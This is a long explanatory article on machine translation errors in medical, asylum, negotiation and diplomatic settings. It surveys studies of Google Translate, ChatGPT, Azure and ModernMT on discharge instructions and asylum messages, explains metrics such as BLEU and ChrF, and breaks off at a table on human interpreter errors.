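# Machine translation errors in negotiation, diplomacy, medicine and asylum proceedings

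## How automated translation works and why its errors are hard to notice

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. The software may be a dedicated translation system or a large language model, the kind of general text-generating system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Professionals use "translation" for written text and "interpreting" for speech, usually live. Software now does both. In April 2026, on the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate, Google reported more than a billion users, around a trillion words translated a month and support for almost 250 languages.

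*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 99.97% of people who use machine translation are not professional translators. It also cites a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the UK, a third of whom had used machine translation at work. Most of that use was in health and social care, with some in legal, emergency and police services. Formal training was uncommon, and many relied on their own devices and on public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT. The app a tourist uses to read a menu may therefore also translate a doctor's instructions or an asylum seeker's account of an arrest. Negotiators and diplomats use the same technology, and a wrong word can prevent an agreement.

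### From source text to translation

A neural translation system is a network of adjustable numbers that developers fit to parallel text: millions of sentences with a human translation beside each, taken from parliamentary records, manuals, subtitles and web pages. To translate, the software cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects its neighbours as well as the token itself, so that "bank" beside "river" gets different numbers from "bank" beside "loan". A decoder then outputs the translation one token at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already output. For a source x and a translation made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

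P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network until it assigns high probabilities to the human translations it learns from. To translate a new sentence, the software searches for a translation whose token probabilities have a high product. The formula doesn't account for the consequences of an error, so a missing "not" counts as one token, just as a missing "very" does, even though losing "not" can reverse the meaning.

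A large language model also outputs one token at a time, but most of the text it learns from has no translation attached. It is trained to predict the next token, then trained further to follow instructions. The prompt contains both the user's request and the source text, and the model produces the translation as a continuation. This lets a user supply a whole document, a glossary, or the information that the text is a hospital discharge sheet, whereas older dedicated systems usually translated sentence by sentence. It also makes new errors possible, because the model can continue the prompt with a summary, a softened paraphrase, or an answer to a question in the source text instead of a translation.

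Developers can have a system generate several drafts and choose the best, though a live conversation leaves little time for this. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the field's main annual comparison of translation systems. For each segment, a language model produces candidate translations one after another, with a prompt that asks for refinement. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and a round-robin vote decides the winner. On the previous year's test set, this pairwise comparison clearly beat scoring each candidate on its own.

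### Live speech

Speech translation has traditionally used a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns sound into text, machine translation turns that text into the other language, and speech synthesis reads the result aloud. Only the first program has access to the recording. If a patient says "fifteen" and the recogniser outputs "fifty", the second program will translate "fifty" correctly and the third will pronounce the translation clearly. Errors also accumulate across the stages. If each stage left 95% of sentences intact, and errors fell independently, about 86% would survive all three (0.95³ ≈ 0.857). A plain transcript also omits tone of voice, which may be the only sign that "You took the tablets" was a question.

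Newer systems replace the chain with a single model. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Realtime Voice AI for Translation, Transcription, and Task Handling* describes how OpenAI's conversational model GPT-Realtime-2 handles in a single loop what developers used to build from separate tools. Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, released in June 2026, takes in audio and produces translated audio and text. A single model doesn't lose the recording between steps, but a mumbled "fifteen" is still hard to tell from "fifty". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) also reports that language detection can struggle with non-native accents, similar languages and rapid switches between languages, and that the output can get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. A border interview or a meeting between two delegations may well involve all of these conditions.

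Timing is the other difficulty. Most speech translators wait for the speaker to stop (PPC Land, 2026), but Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, released in June, translates while the speaker is still talking. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes a trade-off between waiting for context and keeping in step with the speaker. In the German sentence "Ich unterschreibe den Vertrag nicht" ("I am not signing the contract"), the word for "not" comes last, so a translation that starts early can say "I am signing the contract" before the speaker reaches "nicht".

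Google's figures for the successor model show the trade-off. According to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026), Gemini 4 Live Translate begins 1.83 seconds after the speaker does, down from 3.20 seconds. The average delay between a spoken word and its translation rose from 4.00 to 4.81 seconds, and quality rose from 0.54 to 0.64 on a scale that ends at 1. Google tested 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs and scored quality with an automated count of translation errors, so 0.64 does not mean that 64% of the words were right. The test also did not directly measure performance in hospital wards or interview rooms.

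### Kinds of error

Pronouns can be mistranslated when one language marks a distinction that the other doesn't. Dari, an official language of Afghanistan, has one pronoun for both "he" and "she". English requires a choice, and when the sentence gives no clue, the system tends to use whichever pronoun was more common in its training text, so a woman in a witness's story can become a man. In one asylum case, an applicant's "I" was translated as "we". A dropped negation does more damage even though only one word is lost, because it turns a denial such as "I did not join the militia" into a confession.

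Machine translation can get numbers and names wrong, though they look safe because software can often copy them unchanged. Copying a number can change its meaning. Many Germans write a point where English has a comma, so an English-speaking nurse would read a German doctor's "1.500 mg" as 1.5 milligrams instead of 1,500. Names can be mistaken for ordinary words. The man's name Omid is also the Persian word for hope, so "Omid came to the house that night" can be translated as "Hope came to the house that night", which removes a witness from the statement.

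The best documented errors involve word sense. *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which Khoong and colleagues ran emergency department discharge instructions through Google Translate. One instruction told the patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until speaking to the kidney doctor. In a hospital "hold" means stop taking, but the Chinese translation told the patient to keep taking it. The paper also describes a 2017 case in which Facebook's built-in translation rendered a Palestinian man's "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

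The remaining errors are omission and invention. A sentence such as "They beat my brother and, when he fell, me" can lose everything after "brother" and still read as complete. Invented content, usually called hallucination, has no basis in the original. In speech translation, it can begin at the recognition stage, when the system transcribes words that nobody spoke. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the company's transcription models may hallucinate.

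### Adequacy and fluency

Researchers judge a translation on adequacy and fluency. Adequacy is how fully it keeps the meaning of the original. Fluency is how naturally it reads in its own language, whether or not the meaning is right. A translation that wrongly tells a patient to keep taking the kidney medicine can be perfectly fluent, but its inadequacy is dangerous.

Anyone who reads the target language can judge a translation's fluency, but judging its adequacy means comparing it with the source text, which takes both languages. A person who needs a translation usually lacks one of them. Deng and colleagues interviewed an obstetric surgeon who used Google Translate only for Spanish, to confirm a word, because in Spanish the surgeon could tell whether the output was correct.

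Neural systems are prone to producing fluent but inaccurate translations, which such a reader cannot detect. In the formula above, each token depends on the source and on the tokens already output. When the source gives weak evidence (a rare word, a noisy recording, an unfamiliar dialect), the tokens already output have more influence, and the system continues with fluent wording that is common in its training text. Earlier statistical systems assembled translations from stored phrases, and their failures were often visibly garbled, which gave readers a warning that neural systems have largely removed.

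In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), a pilot study, users reacted more strongly to errors of fluency than to errors of adequacy. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that smooth text and easy dialogue can make a translation seem more reliable than it is, and that the overconfident tone of language models strengthens this effect.

Even people who know both languages cannot always judge a translation reliably. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) calls human scoring the gold standard but also unreliable, because evaluators differ in skill, training, motivation and leniency. Automated scores can also be hard to interpret. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge built from a language model, which scores translations without a correct version to compare against. It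 gave machine translations corrected by people the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while translations people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may favour wording that stays close to the structure of the source. The paper leaves the question open because it lacked human judgments.

### Low-resource languages and dialects

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, such as Tigrinya, Somali or Dari. Parallel text is even scarcer and often comes from a few kinds of sources, especially scripture, that are little help in translating kidney medicine or detention orders. Dialects are also poorly represented in training data. Written Arabic mostly follows a standard that nobody speaks at home, so a Moroccan farmer's speech differs much more from the training data than a news bulletin does.

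Deng and colleagues note that machine translation has improved much faster for well-resourced languages, and that users may not adjust their trust when they switch to a language it translates less well. A clinician who has had good results in Spanish has no obvious reason to expect worse in Tigrinya, since the app looks the same and the output reads just as well.

This problem is worse because interpreters are hardest to find in many of the languages where the software is weakest. The 20 US clinicians in the study by Deng and colleagues generally preferred professional interpreters. But one of them, a family physician, described turning to Google Translate out of desperation, mostly for rarer languages, after 15 minutes on hold for an interpreter at six in the morning.

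### What the four settings share

In medicine, asylum proceedings, negotiation and diplomacy, at least one party cannot check the translation, and often neither can. The parties are also unequal or distrustful. A patient may be reluctant to interrupt a doctor over an odd phrase, and an applicant who disputes a translated statement can seem to be changing their story. Negotiators and diplomats half expect the other side to slant what it says, so they can easily take a mistranslation for something the speaker meant. Carpuat and colleagues cite experiments in which imperfect translation made people more likely to misread a partner's intent and to confuse the software's errors with the partner's own.

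Translation errors are also hard to notice because people often discover them late, if at all. A tourist sent to the wrong platform finds out within minutes, but a patient misled by a mistranslated discharge sheet is already at home, and an asylum officer who refuses a claim over a contradiction may never learn that the software created it.

The settings differ in form and in how much time they leave for correction:

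| Setting | Usual exchange | Chance to correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Spoken dialogue in the consultation; one-way written instructions afterwards | Good while the patient is in the room, poor after that |
| Asylum | Spoken interview; written statements and evidence | Often only on appeal, if someone who knows both languages reads the file |
| Negotiation | Dialogue, spoken or written, then a text to sign | Good until signature, if a party suspects the software |
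| Diplomacy | Closed talks; public speeches and posts | Fair in talks, poor once a wrong version has spread |

### The systems in use in late 2026

Google announced a Gemini upgrade to Google Translate's engine on 12 December 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. The Decoder's *Google's new live translation beta uses Gemini to preserve tone and rhythm* reports that the improved text translation started in the US and India, with English and nearly 20 other languages. That was a small part of the product's range, so an improvement in Spanish may not have reached Somali at the same time. In February, Sheets (2026) announced in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply* that the app had begun to offer alternative wordings, with advice on when to use each.

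OpenAI has a separate translation tool, ChatGPT Translate. Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reported that the company had not confirmed which model ran it at launch, so a hospital would find it hard to know whether any published test applies. People also translate with general models directly. *Hy-MT3* (2026), which presents a family of dedicated translation models, cites Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol among the general models of that autumn. Larger models appear to translate better. The automated judge in the FACET paper ranked large general systems near the top and small open models near the bottom, which is a concern for any institution that runs a small model on its own machines to keep records confidential.

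*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced Google's current speech translation model on 2 December 2026, and *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) reported its arrival in Google Translate and the video-call service Google Meet. OpenAI's counterpart, GPT-Realtime-Translate, dates from May and takes more than 70 input languages but has only 13 output languages, according to *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (OpenAI, 2026). For most of those input languages, a doctor could use the model to understand a patient but not to reply in the patient's language.

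Most published studies of translation errors in medicine and asylum work tested Google Translate before it used Gemini, early chat models, or phone apps that waited for each speaker to finish. Today's systems can use more context, which should help with a word like "hold". But systems that translate continuous speech may commit to a translation before they have heard enough, a risk those studies could not have measured. An error rate from 2019 or 2023 therefore applies to the software of that year. It may be too high for a Spanish leaflet translated now, and it is weak evidence about a live interview in Tigrinya.

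## What experts find when they score translated documents

To find out how often translations go wrong, researchers ask people who know both languages to compare each translation with the original and score it. Medical studies have mostly used the instructions hospitals give patients at discharge. These are hard for software to translate because doctors write them in a hurry and use many drug names and abbreviations.

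### Google Translate before the chat models

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 free-text instructions from an emergency department, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese output back into English. Two clinicians then compared each sentence with the original, and a third settled disagreements. They found that 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese ones kept the content. Of the 647 sentences in each language, mistranslations in 15 Spanish sentences (2%) and 50 Chinese ones (8%) could have caused clinically significant or life-threatening harm.

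The instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" was mistranslated into both Spanish and Chinese. In another Chinese translation, "ED", short for emergency department, became "education department". An instruction to take 5 mg of Valium every eight hours for muscle spasms became "every 8 hours take 5 mg muscle spasm" when translated into Chinese and back into English.

Some errors were faithful translations of mistakes in the English. A clinician had typed "low back stain" for "low back strain", and both translations described a mark on the patient's back. An English reader corrects a slip like that without noticing it. When the researchers controlled for the other features, only spelling and grammar mistakes in the original predicted inaccurate translation, raising the odds about 2.6 times in each language.

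Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, asked native speakers of seven languages to score 20 common phrases. Accuracy ranged from 94% in Spanish and 90% in Tagalog down to 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian, according to the summary in Rao, McGee and Seideman's *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024). Rao and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of advice on the 100 most-used drugs, in which Google Translate got only 38.2% of the counselling points right in Spanish, compared with 54.1% in Arabic and 76.5% in Chinese. The type of text and the strictness of the raters can evidently matter as much as the language.

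### Chat models

In May 2023 Rao and colleagues gave two handouts from a children's urology clinic, 132 sentences in total, to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Google Translate. One professional translator per language marked the errors without knowing which program had made them. In Spanish, ChatGPT got 3.8% of sentences wrong and Google Translate 18.1%. In Vietnamese, ChatGPT did worse, at 24.2% to Google Translate's 10.6%. Both did badly in Russian, with ChatGPT at 35.6% and Google Translate at 41.6%.

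ChatGPT's worst error was replacing the last paragraph of the circumcision handout with invented text in both Russian and Vietnamese, a kind of error Google Translate did not make. The Russian translator also found no relation between the source's list of warning signs, which covers bleeding, fever and pus, and ChatGPT's translation of it. The ChatGPT model tested, GPT-3.5, is long obsolete, and its error rates are weak evidence about current models.

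Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT, using the newer GPT-4, with Google Translate and professional translators. They rated whole documents, translations of 20 standardized paediatric instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. In Spanish and Portuguese, both programs had low rates of clinically significant errors, similar to the professionals' rates, according to the journal's publisher, the American Academy of Pediatrics (2024). In Haitian Creole, the share with potentially significant errors was 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals (Medical Xpress, 2024). These percentages fit 20, 14 and 5 ratings out of 60, or three ratings per document. That is enough to separate the programs from the professionals, but hardly enough to rank one program above the other.

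Raters preferred the professional translation most often in Haitian Creole (48.3%) and only 15% of the time in Spanish. They also preferred it 43.3% of the time in Portuguese, where the machines had made few serious errors, so a machine translation can be safe and still read worse than a professional's.

Standardized instructions are cleaner than what doctors type during a shift. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) returned to patient-specific emergency instructions, testing GPT-4 and Google Translate in Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both programs translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. The researchers put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. A conference poster, *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation*, appears to give early results from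 the same study. It used 50 real instructions, and in Chinese GPT scored 94.6% and Google Translate 89.5%. Khoong worked on both this study and the 2019 one, and both measured sentence accuracy. Google's Chinese score rose from 81% to about 90%, probably because the software improved, although the instructions were different.

The most recently published comparison, Wu, Mackey and colleagues' *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (April 2026), tested ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate as they were in September 2024. The programs translated emergency instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, which researchers seldom test. ChatGPT averaged 3.79 on a five-point scale, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The gap was clear only in Albanian, where ChatGPT scored 3.75 and Google Translate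 3.19.

Copilot and Google Translate each produced three translations that could have harmed a patient, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese, and ChatGPT produced none. This is limited evidence, because each program translated only four sets of instructions, each five to seven sentences long, into three languages, and one translator per language scored them all. A program that made a harmful translation one time in five would still make none in 12 about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The translators' comments are more useful than the average scores. In instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, Google Translate translated "dates" into Albanian as "appointments". ChatGPT left the word "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate", which the translator recorded but did not count as harmful. All three programs translated the name of a medicine in the chest pain instructions, but the translators wanted it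 left in English so that patients could find it at the pharmacy.

### A blinded comparison with professional translators

Most of these studies lack a human translation for comparison, and the one by Brewster and colleagues used standardized text. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared professional and machine translations of 34 real instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's dedicated neural system, each translated them into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali. The hospital had also tried a large language model on a few instructions. Its language staff preferred the dedicated system's output, and its informatics leaders worried about hallucination.

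The researchers cut the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Two other professional translators per language scored the sections without being told which version was the machine's, and the same person always scored both versions of an instruction. They rated the severity of errors from 1 to 5, where 1 meant harm to the patient, 2 impaired care, 3 delayed care, 4 an unclear effect and 5 no effect. Scores of 1 to 3 counted as clinically impactful. In one example from the scoring table, a warning to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a warning about a test tube. This error scored 1. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which scored 2.

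| Language | Sections with an impactful error, AI | Sections, professional | Whole documents with one, AI | Documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

For Spanish, the study tested whether the machine was "noninferior", meaning less than 0.2 points worse than the professionals on the five-point scale. On severity, the average gap was 0.03 and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.14, so the machine passed. It also passed on adequacy, but it narrowly failed on meaning, where the interval reached exactly 0.20, and clearly failed on fluency.

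The professional and machine translations both score 7% in the Spanish row because each had ten bad sections. The professionals' ten were in four documents and the machine's were in eight, so twice as many patients would go home with a faulty sheet if the machine's version were used. The difference is not statistically significant and may be chance, but a test of only 34 documents could also miss a real doubling.

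The Somali translations were bad in every respect, with an average severity score of 2.43, close to "impairs care", and an average fluency score of 2.08. Neural systems often produce fluent text that is wrong, but these translations were not fluent. A Somali parent could probably see that the sheet was garbled, though the nurse handing it over could not. The hospital could do little to improve the Somali output. It had trained the system on professionally translated documents in Spanish (1,917), Vietnamese (433) and Chinese (216), but Microsoft did not offer that option for Somali. Bilingual staff judged that the training improved only the Vietnamese output.

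Martos and colleagues note that the translators may sometimes have guessed from the style which version was the machine's. Different people scored each language, so the Chinese and Vietnamese rows are not strictly comparable. The gap within each row is much more reliable, and guesses about style can hardly explain a difference of 92% against 13%.

More than half of the professional translators' Chinese documents contained an error that the raters thought could at least delay care. Either professional translation is often faulty, or these raters were strict. In both cases, a machine's error rate is hard to interpret when the researchers did not score a human translation by the same rules.

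### Sentences, sections and documents

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies about Chinese comes from the length of text they scored. Khoong and colleagues found potential for serious harm in 8% of translated sentences. Kong and colleagues, who also scored sentences, found at least 90% accuracy. Martos and colleagues found impactful errors in 52% of sections, each several sentences long, and in 88% of whole documents, where one bad sentence was enough to count the document.

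If a fraction p of sentences contain an error, and errors fall independently, the chance that a document of n sentences contains at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of translated sentences contain an error, the chance that a 20-sentence document contains at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance rises to 33% at an error rate of 2% and to 81% at 8%. A hospital told that 99% of sentences are safe should therefore expect nearly one in five patients given a 20-sentence sheet to go home with an error in it.

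Khoong and colleagues' instructions averaged about 6.5 sentences. At their sentence error rates, about 14% of the Spanish documents and 41% of the Chinese ones would contain a potentially harmful error. A section in the Seattle study would hold perhaps three or four sentences. At the 2019 rate for Chinese, between 21% and 28% of such sections would contain a harmful error, but the Seattle translators found harmful errors in 52%. Scoring by section rather than by sentence therefore explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

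Several other differences have the same effect. The Seattle scale counted delayed care as impactful, which may be a lower bar than clinically significant harm. The Seattle raters read the Chinese directly, while the clinicians in 2019 read an English back-translation, in which a translator may have tidied up clumsy wording. The two studies also used different companies' software.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, since a document full of abbreviations will have several errors and a plain one may have none. Clustering leaves the sentence error rate unchanged but lowers the share of documents affected. If 1% of sentences contain an error and each document has 20 sentences, that share could be anywhere from 1%, if a few documents were wrong in every sentence, to 20%, if no document had more than one error. The Seattle results show mild clustering.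 If the bad sections in the machine's Chinese translations had been distributed independently, about 96% of documents would have contained at least one, but 88% did.

For a hospital deciding whether to use a translation program, the whole document is usually the right unit for scoring, because that is what a patient takes home. Length still matters a great deal, since a long document has many more places for errors. The Seattle instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words.

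### From a score to a patient

Each of these harm ratings is a clinician's or translator's estimate of what a patient might do after reading a sentence. None of the studies tracked whether patients misread an instruction, took the wrong dose or missed an appointment, so none of them gives a rate of injury.

The forecast could be wrong in either direction. A parent who has fed a child through a nasogastric tube for weeks will know that "test tube" is a mistake. Patients may also remember what the doctor said, or ask a relative who reads English. But the Seattle raters saw the English beside each translation, so they knew that "changes in poetry" should have been "changes in sensation", and may have found the rest of a muddled paragraph clearer than a patient would. Researchers can reduce this problem by including the people who will use the text. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*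 (2025), family caregivers scored translations alongside linguists and clinicians, though caregivers who score a text are still reading it under test conditions rather than while looking after a sick child.

The scores also don't compare machine translation with what a patient would otherwise have received. Martos and colleagues write that a professional translation takes 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances and more often several days, by which time the patient has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language got discharge instructions in it, so for many patients the alternative to a machine translation is instructions in English. Khoong and colleagues recommended giving patients both the English and the machine translation, with a warning about the translation, and having them read the translation while someone explains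 the instructions aloud. For a Spanish speaker, a translation with errors in 7% of its sections may well be better than English alone, but the same seems unlikely to be true of the Somali translations.

### Messages in Belgian asylum centres

Many asylum seekers speak languages that medical studies rarely cover. The fullest expert scoring in those languages comes from Belgium, where researchers at Ghent University built a translation tool for reception centres. Staff write messages about appointments, house rules, repairs and transport in Dutch, French or English, and residents receive machine translations on WhatsApp. These messages are very different from an asylum interview, and the designers left sensitive conversations to other forms of language support.

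*MaTIAS* (De Wilde, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports two rounds of scoring for a tool of the same name, short for Machine Translation to Inform Asylum Seekers. The tool uses ModernMT, a commercial translation system that the team customised with professionally translated messages. In May and June 2025, 28 language experts assessed 90 messages across 14 languages. Quality varied widely, and the Tigrinya, Somali and Persian (Farsi) translations were below standard. In March 2026, one expert in each of five languages assessed 40 messages that staff had written while testing the tool. The Arabic, Persian and Somali translations were acceptable, though they sometimes took effort to understand. The Pashto translations were too formal and far from the way people speak. The Tigrinya translations often lost the core meaning, and the researchers judged them too poor to use.

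Somali and Persian translations appear to have improved between the rounds, but the comparison is weak because the messages were different and, in 2026, only one person judged each language. The finding on Tigrinya is more reliable because both rounds support it.

Tigrinya was also one of the languages staff translated into most often during the trial in seven centres, yet the residents' feedback was very positive. De Wilde and colleagues don't break that feedback down by language, so the praise may have come mainly from Arabic or Turkish speakers. Staff also collected the feedback themselves, and people who depend on a centre for a bed may not want to criticise its new app. Some residents never read the messages. Satisfaction is also a poor check on accuracy because residents may notice an error late or never.

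Macken, van Hest and colleagues (2025) had chosen ModernMT with automatic scores, because experts in 14 languages are expensive and slow to recruit. They report in *Machine Translation to Inform Asylum Seekers* that few of these scores worked. Newer metrics use a neural network to compare meanings, but several did not support Tigrinya, Somali or Pashto. Metrics that count matching words worked poorly on Tigrinya because the scoring software failed to separate punctuation from words. The team therefore used ChrF, which counts matching sequences of characters. They also found that translations from English scored higher than those from Dutch or French, the languages Belgian staff are most likely to write in.

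### BLEU, and the Dari results

The best-known automatic score is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how far a machine translation shares its wording with a human one, called the reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the machine's version that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of matching word pairs, and p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of three and four words. BP is a penalty that equals 1 unless the machine's version is shorter than the reference. It prevents a system from scoring well by translating only the easy words.

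In the kidney medicine example, suppose the correct reference translation is "Stop taking the kidney medicine until you speak to your kidney doctor", and a machine writes "Keep taking the kidney medicine until you speak to your kidney doctor". The machine's version matches 11 of the 12 words, 10 of the 11 pairs of adjacent words, 9 of the 10 triples and 8 of the 9 runs of four. The product of these fractions is 8/12, and its fourth root is about 0.90, so the dangerous translation scores 90. Another machine writes "Do not take your renal medication before talking with the nephrologist", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares only the words "your" and "the" with the reference, and no pair of adjacent words.

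Researchers normally add up the matches over a whole test set, which evens out such accidents when they compare two similar systems on the same text. This also means that one reversed instruction among 2,000 sentences hardly changes the total. Comparing BLEU scores across languages is risky because some languages express in one word what English says in four, and others have no standard spelling.

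In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Brown and colleagues (2026) retested commercial systems on TICO-19, a set of pandemic-related sentences that researchers and aid organisations prepared in 2020, covering many languages that humanitarian groups need. They tested Microsoft's and Google's translation services, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. They treated a BLEU score of 30 as the threshold for usability, following Google's guidance, which describes 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations" and 10 to 19 as "hard to get the gist". The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the systems that handled each language.

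| Language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 25.2–33.1 | 43.7–48.1 |
| Farsi | 25.3–29.8 | 37.8–43.4 |
| Dari | 15.2–18.5 | 31.2–38.4 |
| Pashto | 12.8–22.5 | 32.2–43.9 |
| Kurdish (Kurmanji) | 8.4–14.8 | 28.2–41.8 |
| Kurdish (Sorani) | 5.5–10.4 | 26.3–33.6 |
| Somali | 7.6–17.0 | 15.3–18.7 |
| Tigrinya (two varieties) | 3.1–6.8 | 18.0–29.9 |

All three systems that handled Dari passed the threshold when translating it into English, but none came close when translating English into Dari. Google's service did not offer Dari. If the scores are a fair guide, an official could get the sense of a letter from an Afghan applicant, but the applicant would struggle with the official's reply. Somali and Tigrinya translations missed the threshold in both directions, though the best scores for Tigrinya into English were only just below it.

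The gap between the two directions is probably real. These systems learn from far more English than Dari, so they write English better. But BLEU may exaggerate the gap. Dari and Farsi are closely related, yet each system scored 7 to 10 points lower when translating into Dari than into Farsi. A system that used Iranian wording where the reference had Afghan wording would lose points even if most Dari readers understood it. The translators of the Dari reference also worked from the Farsi translation, so a good translation directly from English might well differ from theirs.

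A single metric is weak evidence of translation quality, as the Somali results show. Microsoft's translations from English scored 17.0 on BLEU, the best of the four systems and nearly twice Google's 8.9. On BERTScore, one of the neural metrics, Google scored higher, with 0.86 to Microsoft's 0.75, though according to Macken and colleagues BERTScore doesn't support Somali. Microsoft's high BLEU score evidently didn't make its translations safe for patients, since its Somali had clinically impactful errors in 92% of sections in the Seattle study.

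High scores may also be inflated, because some of the TICO-19 sentences come from public sources such as Wikinews and PubMed, which the companies may have used as training material. In translation from English into Spanish, all four systems scored between 57 and 62 on news sentences, but only 36 or 37 on conversational medical sentences, which come from a source that isn't public. Bansal and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of overlap, not proof, because there were only 141 conversational sentences and the two kinds of text differ in other ways. Still, the systems scored about 20 points lower on the sentences in the set that are closest to what a doctor would say to a patient.

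Bansal and colleagues had run the same sentences through Microsoft's and Google's services in 2023, and some scores had since fallen. Microsoft's scores for translation from English fell in almost every language. Pashto dropped from 21.1 to 12.8, and Arabic dropped from 30.3 to 25.2, below the threshold. Google's Pashto score fell from 26.1 to 22.5. Nobody outside the companies knows why, although the researchers suggest that the companies may have changed the underlying models or tuned them for other kinds of text. An institution that had tested its translation service in 2023 would have had no notice of the change. The neural metrics also showed a general decline at Microsoft, which matters because Bansal and colleagues concede that BLEU "has long outlived its shelf-life". They had no budget for human raters and would have struggled to find them for some of the languages.

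### Newer models in the same languages

The Ghent group has come closest to testing 2026 models in these languages. In *Multilingual Communication in the Asylum Context*, Moerman, Tezcan and Macken (2026) translated 100 of the MaTIAS messages with ModernMT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models that Google released in January 2026. ModernMT could draw on a store of 358 professionally translated sentences. For each new sentence, the language models' prompt included the 15 most similar examples from the same store.

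Averaged over 14 languages, ModernMT scored 66.6 on ChrF, Gemini 65.4 and the largest TranslateGemma 62.1. ModernMT stayed ahead in Pashto and, narrowly, in Somali. In Tigrinya, Gemini scored 43.0 against ModernMT's 34.3, the first sign of real progress in that language in these studies. Adding a short list of good translations to the prompt raised TranslateGemma's Tigrinya score from 14.0 to 30.0. A reception centre could compile such a list far more easily than it could train a model.

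However, choosing Gemini would mean sending residents' messages to Google. TranslateGemma can run on the centre's own computers, but it scored 13 points lower than Gemini in Tigrinya.

The experts' judgments did not always match these scores. ModernMT's Pashto scored 66.8, the same as its Arabic, but the expert who read real Pashto messages in March 2026 found them stiff and unlike ordinary speech. Its Persian scored only 54.0, yet the Persian expert found the messages acceptable. Among the three low-resource languages, Moerman and colleagues found almost no correlation between ChrF and COMET, a widely used neural metric. They used no human raters for the new models, so it is still unknown whether a Tigrinya speaker could rely on Gemini's messages.

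## Side-by-side tests of AI and human interpreters in medical consultations

A hospital can have a written translation checked before releasing it, but in a consultation the patient answers the translated question within seconds, and the doctor's next question depends on that answer. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies of AI translation in health care concern written material and that evidence on live interpreting is sparse. The main tests of spoken translation use a professional interpreter as the standard, so it matters how often professionals make mistakes.

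### How often human interpreters make mistakes

*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies. One, from 2012, compared professional interpreters with ad hoc ones, meaning relatives, bystanders or untrained staff. The researchers analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors, about 33 per visit, and judged that 18% could have had clinical consequences.

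| Who interpreted | Visits | Errors with possible clinical consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 20 | 12% |
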